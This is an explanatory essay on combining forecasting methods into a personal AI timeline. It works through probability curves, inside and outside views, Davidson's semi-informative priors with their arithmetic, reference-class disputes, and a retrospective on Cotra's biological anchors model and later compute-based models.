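# Combining several methods into one personal forecast of AI timelines

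## What is an all-things-considered AI timeline?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. Often the milestone is transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers, officials and people choosing careers use timelines to judge which projects have time to produce results. Forecasters have no agreed method. Some count how often comparable things have happened before, some model the growth of computing power and research effort, and some rely on surveys or on people with good forecasting records. An all-things-considered timeline is one person's overall forecast after weighing the results of these methods and anything the methods leave out.

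The methods can disagree by a lot. In January 2023 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the best-known estimates. Among explicit models, its staff gave the most weight to Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors". Cotra used brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. Her median was 2052. The staff ranked Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" second. It treats AI research so far as a series of failed attempts and uses them to estimate the chance that a later attempt succeeds. Its median was later than 2100.

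If you take both of these forecasts seriously, you can't average their medians, because there is no midpoint between 2052 and "later than 2100". To combine them, you need to know more about each forecast than its median. Epoch AI's staff chose weights and pooled the estimates, but warned that the weights need not match anyone's all-things-considered view.

### A curve rather than a date

A full timeline is a cumulative probability curve. For each year *t*, it gives F(*t*), the probability that the milestone arrives by the end of that year. The curve never falls, and it need not reach 100%, since the milestone might never arrive.

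In Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's model gives probabilities of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, while Davidson's gives 6%, 11% and 20%. The two forecasts are close for 2030 and differ almost entirely over later years, which their medians alone don't show.

People usually boil a curve down to one of three statistics:

- The median is the year in which F reaches 50%.
- The mode is the single most likely year, where the curve climbs fastest.
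- The 80% interval runs from the year F reaches 10% to the year it reaches 90%. A well-calibrated forecaster finds the truth outside such intervals one time in five.

AI timelines tend to be right-skewed, with probability concentrated in the near future and a tail that extends over decades.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
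| 2028 | 15% | 21% |
| 2029 | 12% | 33% |
| 2030 | 10% | 43% |
| 2031 | 8% | 51% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% | 71% |
| 2037–2046 | 14% | 85% |
| 2047–2056 | 7% | 92% |
| Later or never | 8% | 100% |

The mode is 2028, but there is a 79% chance that the milestone comes later. The median is 2031, but that year has only an 8% probability, and 2030 through 2032 together have about 22%. The 80% interval runs from 2028 to about 2054. The mean is not useful, because any probability on "never" makes it infinite. Someone with this forecast can truthfully say both that the milestone could well arrive by 2030 and that it will more likely arrive after 2030, so two people who each say one of these things can seem to disagree even if they have the same forecast.

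Real curves look much like this. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses one published by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. It forecasts the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord complains that nearly everyone who is told "four years" will hear "between three and five years".

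Ord also thinks that almost everybody should have a wide curve, because informed people disagree too much for any of them to be confident that the others are wrong. He adds that most of the experts have wide curves themselves. This warning against false precision seems right both for professionals and for forecasters who follow others, but the right width can change because evidence can arrive quickly. Kokotajlo's curve, for example, is already out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote and which was published in November, puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

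### Where the inside and outside views come from

Forecasters often describe the clash between a model like Cotra's and one like Davidson's as a clash between the inside view and the outside view. The idea is older than those names. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Defense Department that appeared as a journal article in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky separated singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. They argued that plans overrun because people rely on the first and neglect the second. A building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or freak weather. Each of these is unlikely, but with ten independent problems at 5% apiece, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Padding the schedule rarely helps enough, because the padded figure stays close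 to the original guess. Kahneman and Tversky advised asking how long similar projects usually take.

Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'* describes how a team he worked with in Israel in the 1970s misjudged its own progress on a high-school course on judgment and decision making. After about a year of work, Kahneman had everyone write down how long the draft would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox also rated the present team slightly below average. Until asked, Fox had not applied any of this to the team's own prospects, and had written down an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway. The book took another eight years, and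 nobody ever used it.

The story is weak evidence, as Kahneman admits when he calls the accuracy of Fox's figures "surely a fluke". A better argument for using a well-chosen set of past cases (a reference class) is that it puts your estimate in roughly the right range and gives you a baseline to adjust using what you know about your own case.

Accounts differ on who named the inside and outside views. Kahneman credits the labels to his partnership with Tversky, and their 1977 report describes an "internal" and an "external" approach. In McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Dan Lovallo recalls coming up with the terms with Kahneman in about 1993. That year, Kahneman and Lovallo published *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, which attributes over-optimistic forecasts to an inside view that anchors predictions on plans and scenarios.

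The 1977 report also explains how to combine both kinds of information. The forecaster starts from the average of the reference class and moves a fraction ρ of the way toward their intuitive estimate, where ρ is the correlation between past predictions and past outcomes. If a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of that type average 4,000, and ρ is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

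This recipe is hard to apply to AI timelines. No one can look up ρ, because there is no record of forecast and actual arrival dates for TAI. The reference class is doubtful too. Kahneman and Tversky counted the date of an effective cure for leukaemia among problems so nearly unique that there is little or no distributional information to use, and TAI looks a lot more like the leukaemia cure than like a new novel. For some cases, they suggested changing the quantity being forecast. For example, it is hard to compare the costs of development projects in different technologies, but you can compare the percentages by which they went over budget.

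### What Kokotajlo wanted to ban

By 2021, "outside view" and "inside view" had come to mean much more than they did in the example of Fox's curriculum teams. Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, listed what people were calling an outside view: using reference classes, extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods by feel, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to a large group, having a hunch that something is improbable, and distrusting any idea that sounds like science fiction. People used "inside view" just as broadly, for everything from a detailed mechanistic model to trusting a few people you admire. Cotra's timelines model had been called both. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

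Reference class forecasting has some support in forecasting research. Kokotajlo objected that people who say "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" gain credibility from that research even when they are relying only on a feeling that AI is weird. Kokotajlo also criticized a habit that bears directly on all-things-considered forecasts: using some outside-view methods, adding inside-view methods if you feel expert enough, and averaging the results with intuitive weights. People treat this as the lesson of the forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but Kokotajlo, who had written a long summary of that research, disagreed. Kokotajlo proposed dropping the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method actually used.

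The diagnosis seems correct, but the remedy is harsher than necessary. People can misuse "reference class" as easily as they misused "outside view", and the old contrast between the particulars of a case and the record of similar cases is still worth naming. The EA Forum wiki entry *Inside vs. outside view* keeps the narrow sense while noting that people also use the terms for other contrasts. From here on, an outside view is a forecast from how often or how fast similar things have happened, and an inside view is a forecast from the particulars of the case, usually a causal model of what drives AI progress. Davidson's estimate is an outside view and Cotra's is an inside view. Following other people's opinions, whether many or few, is deference.

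### Three things a forecaster might mean

When someone says "my timeline is 2030", the number might be any of three things.

A stated AI timeline might be a model output, which is the distribution an explicit model produces before its author adjusts it using judgment. It might be an independent impression, which is what the person would believe based on the arguments alone, without giving weight to what others believe. Or it might be the all-things-considered forecast, which is the one to act on and bet on.

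A model's forecast and its author's all-things-considered forecast can differ by years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, look back at the model behind *AI 2027*. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028. Lifland's own median at the time was 2030, because Lifland expected the model to have undiscovered flaws.

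A consideration can also move from a judgmental correction into the model itself. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model did not use AI companies' revenue. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the forecasters still gave some weight to a revenue trend in their final views. On that trend, revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. By August 2026, the model included revenue as one of three methods for estimating when coding will be automated.

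A model's output also isn't an independent impression if its inputs already defer to other people's views. The August update includes a simple extrapolation of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. One input is the time it takes for the uplift, minus one, to double. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo entered 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Kokotajlo thinks full automation requires an uplift of 20. Getting there from an uplift of 2 takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings, which is 15 months at the faster rate and 21 at the slower one. The adjustment therefore adds about half a year to the result.

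### Making two forecasts comparable

Combining forecasts, or deciding that two people disagree, first requires checking that the forecasts use the same milestone, condition and statistic.

**Milestones.** "AGI" can mean almost anything. The AI Futures Project uses a ladder of narrower terms. Automated Coder (AC) is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the point at which a company would rather rely on automated AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. TED-AI comes higher up. As each rung more or less includes the ones below it, a coherent forecaster should have, for any year,

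P(AC by then) ≥ P(SAR by then) ≥ P(TED-AI by then).

TAI is not on the ladder because it is defined by its effects on the world, which may come some time after the capability. Ord's median for TAI is 2038, eight years after the Kokotajlo median for TED-AI quoted above. Part of that gap is disagreement, and part is the time between two different events. Epoch AI also warned that the forecasts in its review were of different events, including whole-brain emulation and a machine that could pass a demanding Turing test. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists more endpoints in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), including the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible AI takeover, and everyone being dead.

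**Conditions.** In August the AI Futures Project admitted to a muddle of its own. Its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of the authors had been assuming that there would be none. They settled on forecasting what happens if things go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November update likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to put the slowdown back in:

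F(*t*) = P(no slowdown) × F(*t* given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × F(*t* given slowdown).

If, to use invented numbers, your forecast is 60% by some year without a slowdown and 20% with one, and you think a slowdown has a 25% chance, your unconditional forecast is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Kahneman and Tversky list unstated conditions among the causes of overconfidence. Their example is an expert who forecasts a firm's revenue while silently assuming that there will be no war, depression or sabotage. They also report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure of, the truth typically falls outside more than a quarter of the time.

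Forecasts may report different statistics, such as a mode or a median, so their dates aren't always directly comparable. The year in *AI 2027* misled many readers for this reason. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, although the median had already slipped to 2028. Ord quotes two other forecasts that are hard to compare. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to come in 2026–2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave 2045 as the median date for the full automation of remote work. They plainly disagree, but the gap between their dates doesn't measure by how much, because Amodei gave a most-likely range for one milestone and Erdil gave a median for another.

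Some forecasts can be compared directly because they cover the same milestone and year. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all judged that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz put the chance of SAR arriving in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under".

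## What do reference classes say about timing?

In 1956 a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Suppose you went into isolation that year, and the only news you have received since is a yearly update on how many people were working on AI, how much computing power they were using, and whether they had succeeded yet. When should you now expect them to succeed? *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) tries to answer this. It defines success as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. That is roughly TED-AI, so TAI could come later.

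### Laplace's rule and why it fails

The obvious tool is Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace introduced it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AI, the rule treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI. You start by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* years without AGI, your estimate of *p* is 1/(*n* + 2), as if you had also seen one extra success and one extra failure.

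By 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance over the 16 years to 2036 was 16/81, or about 20%.

The 20% estimate is much too high because the rule starts from an unrealistic prior. With no failures yet, it puts *p* at one half, which implies that the Dartmouth researchers had an even chance of finishing within a year and a 91% chance of finishing within ten. Ambitious research projects have much lower odds than that. The 64 failures that followed bring the estimate down a lot, but the starting point still inflates it.

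The rule's answer also depends on the trial length you choose. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

Davidson makes the same complaint about a popular rule of thumb, that something that has lasted *Y* years will probably last about *Y* more. You shouldn't expect somebody to knock down a month-old building next month, because you know how long buildings usually last.

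### The generalised rule

Davidson's fix is to allow more imaginary failures. With one imaginary success and *v* imaginary failures, the chance that the very first year succeeds, which Davidson calls the first-trial probability, is 1/(1 + *v*). After *n* real failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (*v* + *n*)/(*v* + *n* + 1), the chance for the year after that is (*v* + *n* + 1)/(*v* + *n* + 2), and so on. Multiply *k* of these together and everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of at least one success in the next *k* years is therefore

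*k* / (*v* + *n* + *k*).

Laplace's rule is the case *v* = 1. Davidson's central choice is a first-trial probability of 1/300, so *v* = 299. For 2020 to 2036, that gives 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or about 4.2%. For the ten years from 2026, after 70 failed years, it gives 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or about 2.6%.

*v* is the number of years of effort needed for a 50% chance of success. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, in 1956 you would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2255.

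With Davidson's central input, seventy years of failure to build AGI lower the annual chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/370. Someone who started out expecting the problem to take centuries would also have expected decades without success. So the failures alone can't justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 far below 5%. That requires having believed from the outset that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

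Past failures do count against optimistic starting assumptions. Suppose you split your belief equally between first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. The chance of 64 straight failures is 12% if the first-trial probability is 1/10, 61% if it is 1/100 and 94% if it is 1/1000. By 2020 your weights should therefore have shifted to about 7%, 36% and 56%. This lowers your forecast for 2036 from 9.5% under the original weights to 5.4%.

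The other inputs change the estimate less than you might expect. Starting the clock in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain became affordable, raises it from 4.2% to 4.8%. Assigning a 20% initial probability to AGI being impossible lowers it to 3.2%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2% if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson gives the early years less weight to match their slower technological progress, the estimate is about 3%.

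The formula implies that 1956 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, which is plainly false. Davidson checked how much this matters by requiring several independent breakthroughs while keeping the chance of success in the first century the same. This makes the early years much less likely and the later ones somewhat more likely. The figure for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs, or 6.9% with a hundred, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty in the first-trial probability.

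### Where the 1/300 comes from

The result depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability, and Davidson considers four reference classes for setting it. The table's last column applies the formula to the ten years from 2026, with a 1956 start.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goal of a serious research field, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 7.8% |
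| Same class, cautious reading | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Same class, lowest reading Davidson can defend | 1/3000 | 0.3% |
| Transformative technologies that fields are trying to build now | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson considers ambitious research goals the most relevant class. The list has eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, but it leaves out fields that never reached their goals. To try to correct for this, the cautious reading assumes a 25% chance of success in a century.

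The class of technologies that fields are currently trying to build provides a sanity check. If you give every ambitious project a generous first-trial probability, you predict a transformative technology every few years, which is more often than such technologies have appeared in the past.

Davidson assumes that technology has transformed work and society twice. The frequency of such transformations gives only an upper limit on the yearly probability of AGI, because AGI is less likely to arrive in any year than a transformative technology of any kind.

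Mathematical conjectures are the reference class with the best data. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. Davidson still ranks this class last, because proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

The least relevant class has the best data. Estimates from the most relevant class differ more than twentyfold, depending on how you interpret it. Davidson calls all the arguments "fairly weak", uses no formula to combine them, and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

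A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of the method, went further and called the prior "useless", arguing that AI research never had a clear-cut first trial with a sensible probability. In practice, you can avoid the notion of a first trial by asking how likely success was within a century of effort and working backwards. That question is meaningful, though hard to answer.

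### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year may be a poor choice of trial, because far more people work on AI now than in 1970. Davidson alternatively treats each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as one trial. Overall US research effort grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while the number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year over the two decades before 2019. By this measure, a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field.

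This changes the 64 failed years in the formula to about 160 and the next 16 years to about 40. *v* stays at 299, which gives 40/499, or 8%. The same calculation gives 5% for the ten years from 2026. Past failures also count for more, but the extra future attempts have a larger effect.

Counting trials by computing power raises the figure further. Here a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. To compare this with research effort, Davidson used an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score 44-fold, or about 5.5 halvings, while total research effort roughly doubled. So Davidson treats about five doublings of computation as equivalent to one doubling of research effort.

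The answer then depends on the cost of the largest training run in 2036. With the central first-trial probability, it is 7% if that run costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Davidson's central figure of 15% also draws on estimates of the computation in a human lifetime and in the whole of evolution, and gives substantial weight to a late start date. Davidson admits that this departs from the spirit of the exercise. The highest of these three estimates therefore mixes the outside view with the inside view.

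| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson's overall estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. It starts with 30% weight on each of the three counts and 10% on AGI being impossible, then adjusts those weights for the failure to develop AGI by 2020. Cautious inputs give 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, while aggressive inputs give 18% and 35%. Davidson says the weights are intuitive and that other people using the framework would get different results.

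Davidson calculated that his central estimate for AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if there were still no AGI by 2025. There wasn't, so the 8% that people still quote is out of date.

### Growth phases and missing insights

Other outside views use different reference classes. *Phase transitions and AGI*, a contest essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, takes its reference class from the economist Robin Hanson, who fitted the history of world output as a series of phases, each with its own steady growth rate. Output doubled roughly every 100,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 10 years under industry, give or take a factor of two. Hanson estimates that the foraging phase lasted 8.9 doublings and the farming phase 7.5. The industrial phase has already lasted about ten doublings.

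If TAI is whatever AI development sets off the next phase, you can ask how many doublings are left. The essay assumes that the length of a phase follows an exponential distribution whose rate we have to learn from the past. There are 8.9 + 7.5 + 10 = 26.4 doublings on record and two completed phases, and the chance that the current phase ends within *x* more doublings works out as

1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + *x*))².

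For two doublings, that gives a 14% chance of a transition. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so two doublings take about 40 years. The essay gives a 65% chance that AI would cause such a transition, so the chance of TAI within that time is about 9%.

With only two past transitions as data, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. The essay also tries a Pareto distribution, which has a much fatter tail and gives only about a 5% chance of a transition within two doublings, with a median wait of about 175 doublings. The essay rejects this version as physically implausible, since each doubling doubles the whole world economy. The arithmetic seems right to me, but it means the estimate rests partly on physics and not only on history. The history is also uncertain. The foraging phase may have been ten times shorter than Hanson's data suggest, and some people see one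 continuous acceleration instead of Hanson's separate phases, in which case there are no phases to count.

The insight-based model in the Epoch AI review forecasts when AI will arrive from the fraction of the necessary discoveries we already have. Its developers listed past discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, a type of neural network with a form of memory, and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945. The user either guesses the fraction found so far or uses a Pareto distribution for it, and the model extends the line until the set is complete. The straight line is the model's weak point, because discoveries could slow down if researchers have already made the easy ones, or speed up as more people look.

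Epoch AI's summary gives the growth-phase model an 8% chance by 2050 and 21% by 2100, and the insight model 8% and 15%. Davidson's figures are similar, at 11% and 20%. This agreement provides less support than it seems to, because the three models share the same structure. Each takes a quantity that has accumulated without success, spreads the total needed over a long-tailed distribution, and assumes we can't tell how much remains. For example, with a Pareto distribution of exponent 1, the insight model gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m*) that the next *m* discoveries complete the set after the first *n* have not, which is Davidson's formula without the imaginary failures.

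### Reference class tennis

The reference classes so far all give small probabilities, but others, such as predictions from steady trends in computing, give much earlier dates. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, based on when computers would match the brain's operations per second, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach and got the late 2020s. The trend in computing was very steady. The dates changed because forecasters made different assumptions about how much computing would be enough, and no reference class supplies that number.

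The reference class could even be people who wonder about AI timelines. A commenter on the forum version of Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that if the number of such people grows exponentially until AGI arrives, then half of them live within the last doubling. If you're a random member of the group, AGI is probably near. Few forecasters would rely on that argument, but it is hard to name a rule for picking reference classes that excludes this one and keeps the mathematical conjectures.

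Philosophers use the term "reference class problem" for the fact that an event's probability can change with how you classify it. They usually treat this as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of it also arise for the other main interpretations of probability, including the subjectivist one, which defines probability as a degree of belief. So a forecaster can't avoid the problem by calling a timeline a personal opinion.

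*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for somebody making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. The arrival of AGI is an individual case, so if the paper is right, these tools can't settle which reference class to use for it.

In arguments about AI, the problem turns into "reference class tennis", which *The Outside View isn't magic* describes as opposing sides insisting or denying that an example belongs in the class. An early example is a 2005 exchange on a futurist mailing list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on AI risk, wrote that "There *is* no outside view of when AI will arrive", because no past case was similar enough. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, proposed a reference class of past predictions of events supposedly unlike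 anything before, to see how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky replied, also in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, that if a class isn't immediately obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view.

Hanson's class is clever, and somebody could gather the data. But Yudkowsky has a point that if you can invent classes at will, you can usually invent one that supports your view. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he objected to people using the phrase "outside view" to cut off debate, as though a base rate had settled the matter. The best reply, from its comments, is that everyone with a bad forecast thinks their case is exceptional. Investors in the dotcom boom, for example, had reasons why the old rules no longer applied.

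*Multitudinous outside views* raises the concern that if the choice of class is subjective, it's "inside-views all the way down". That is true, but choosing a class is usually a smaller judgment than guessing a date, and you can make it several times and compare the results. Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), recommended picking more than one class and thinking some more if the statistics disagree, advice he credited to the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg. For AGI they do disagree. Classes that use only history put the chance of AGI in the next ten years anywhere from well under 1% to about 8%, and extrapolated computing trends have given dates from 2010 to 2050.

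### What the prior leaves out

Davidson's model deliberately excludes the methods and achievements of AI research, the opinions of AI researchers, and any estimate of how far along we are. It would therefore give the same forecast if the best AI still struggled to play draughts. Davidson concedes that for some people the excluded evidence is the most important.

Leaving out evidence about current AI systems can make the model's probabilities too high or too low. In 2021, Davidson thought its near-term probabilities were too high, because the systems of the day were nowhere near AGI. Today the same omission probably makes them too low. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, based on how fast AI is already speeding up research, while the prior gives a 2.6% chance of AGI over ten years.

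Moving from 2.6% to even odds requires evidence about AI that is about 37 times as likely if AGI arrives within ten years as if it doesn't. Starting from Davidson's revised 4.6%, the factor is about 21. The growth-phase essay ran the same check, found that a median of two more doublings required a factor of about 6, and concluded that the evidence then available fell far short. That was before Epoch AI's January 2023 review, and AI has changed a lot since. Estimating the factor is still useful because it makes you say which observations would be surprising if AGI were decades away.

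The case for the prior is that a forecaster who ignores the details can't be misled by them. Moravec's 1988 argument rested on a real trend and a reasonable comparison with the brain, but its forecast was at least sixteen years too early. Someone using the formula that year, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, would have put the chance of AGI by 2010 at 22/353, or about 6%. People now offering detailed arguments for AGI in 2028 have much better evidence than Moravec had, but they could make the same kind of error, and the prior gives you a baseline that doesn't depend on their arguments.

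Relying on reference classes protects a forecast equally against false and true arguments about AI progress. Davidson advises leaning less on the prior the more confident you are in the inside-view arguments, and says the framework is least useful where a project gives clear signs before it is finished. Davidson's example is a large civilization on Mars, which nobody would forecast from the number of years we have failed to build one, because we would see the rockets leaving long before.

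## How do causal models produce a date?

Causal models start from how good AI has become and how much companies spend on it, which Davidson's prior leaves out. They usually estimate how much of some input a milestone requires and how fast the supply of that input is growing, then calculate when supply will meet the requirement. The input is nearly always computing power, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

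### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model set the pattern for later causal models. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of that year, had taken roughly 10²³ FLOPs to train. Cotra used trends in developers' spending, FLOPs per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency to forecast how that figure would grow. The forecast was in "effective compute", where an algorithm that needs a tenth of the FLOPs for the same result counts the same as ten times as many chips.

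The requirement was much harder to estimate because nobody had built a transformative AI and measured the computation it took, so Cotra used comparisons with biology, called anchors. For several anchors, she started from the computing power of a human brain and estimated how much training it would take to learn tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. For another, she estimated all the computation that animal nervous systems performed over the whole of evolution. She then weighted each anchor by how plausible it seemed. No data could supply those weights, so the forecast depended on her judgment.

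The date then comes from dividing the gap in effective compute by its yearly growth, both measured in orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows *g*-fold each year, closing the gap takes 12 / log₁₀(*g*) years. Cotra expected growth of about 3.6-fold a year, which gives 21.6 years, or 2042. Her own median was about 2050, partly because she expected spending growth to slow eventually.

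This sketch also shows why the weights mattered less than critics assumed. Making the requirement ten times larger adds only 1.8 years. According to Astral Codex Ten, dropping every anchor except a human brain learning tasks of hours to days barely changes the model's date, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. Changing the growth rate has a much bigger effect because the change compounds every year.

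### The growth rate was wrong

Effective compute actually grew about 10.7-fold a year. At that rate the sketch gives 2032 instead of 2042. John Crox did the calculation properly in 2025 by putting Epoch AI's measurements into a model that Davidson published in 2023. Davidson's model extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With the measured growth rates, Davidson's model gave 2030.

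Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to get about 30% more efficient each year, but they got about 200% more efficient. Cotra's main source was the same ImageNet analysis that Davidson used to compare computing power with research effort. It found that the computation needed for a given score halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain per year. Cotra then lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet.

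You can see what each choice cost by changing only that input in the sketch:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Date in the sketch |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's forecast) | 2042 |
| 1.7-fold (ImageNet, without the adjustment) | 2038 |
| 3-fold (measured later) | 2033 |

The adjustment went in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on the difficulty of the task. Matching a 2012 image classifier was easy, and researchers had already found most of the compute savings there, while many remained to be found at the frontier of AI.

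Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the input she had researched least. At the time, the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a complicated-looking model can depend on one or two rough guesses, and gave this input as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out that Cotra had entered key growth rates as single values instead of distributions. As a result, the model was overconfident and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. In the sketch, 2-fold growth a year gives a date of 2060 and 10.7-fold growth gives 2032, so accounting for uncertainty about this number would have widened the forecast by decades.

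A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested a less flattering explanation for the miss. Social pressure may have more or less fixed the date in advance, so that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, another input would have shifted to keep the date sounding reasonable. Nobody can test this, but other modelers can guard against it by choosing their inputs without looking at the results. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasters had tried to do this, except that Lifland had seen the output of a simplified model before setting some of its inputs.

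### Yudkowsky's attack

Yudkowsky attacked the whole method in 2021. He didn't believe you could tell from the anchors how much computation an AI would need, and he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build an airplane in 1900 and plenty of people could in 1920, but you couldn't have found the date by extending a trend in some input. He thought nobody knew when AGI would arrive, but if forced to say which way Cotra was wrong, he would say her timelines were too long.

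Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast should be earlier, and by 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. His reason, that a new approach would arrive first, hasn't held up so far, because AI has kept improving through more computing power and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed. But part of his argument holds even if no new approach arrives. If current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find something better, so the date should be earlier than the one you get by extending current methods. A forecaster can use this argument against any model with a distant median.

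The model's structure held up and its strangest-looking part caused little error, but a neglected growth rate made its date wrong by about twenty years.

### Replacing the brain with benchmarks

The AI Futures Model keeps Cotra's effective compute but drops her brain-based estimates of how much is required, on the grounds that current AI systems now provide better evidence than biology does.

The model simulates a leading AI company. Computing power, human staff and AI labor produce software progress, which raises effective compute. Better AI then automates more coding, which speeds up further progress. Growth can slow if, for instance, chip production or investment can't keep up. The forecasters run the simulation many times with inputs drawn from ranges, and the model's output is the spread of results.

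To get a date for the Automated Coder (AC), they still have to decide how much effective compute it requires. To do that, they need a quantity that people can measure today, that rises with effective compute, and whose value at AC they can guess. In December 2025 they used only the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. By August 2026 they had added coding uplift and revenue.

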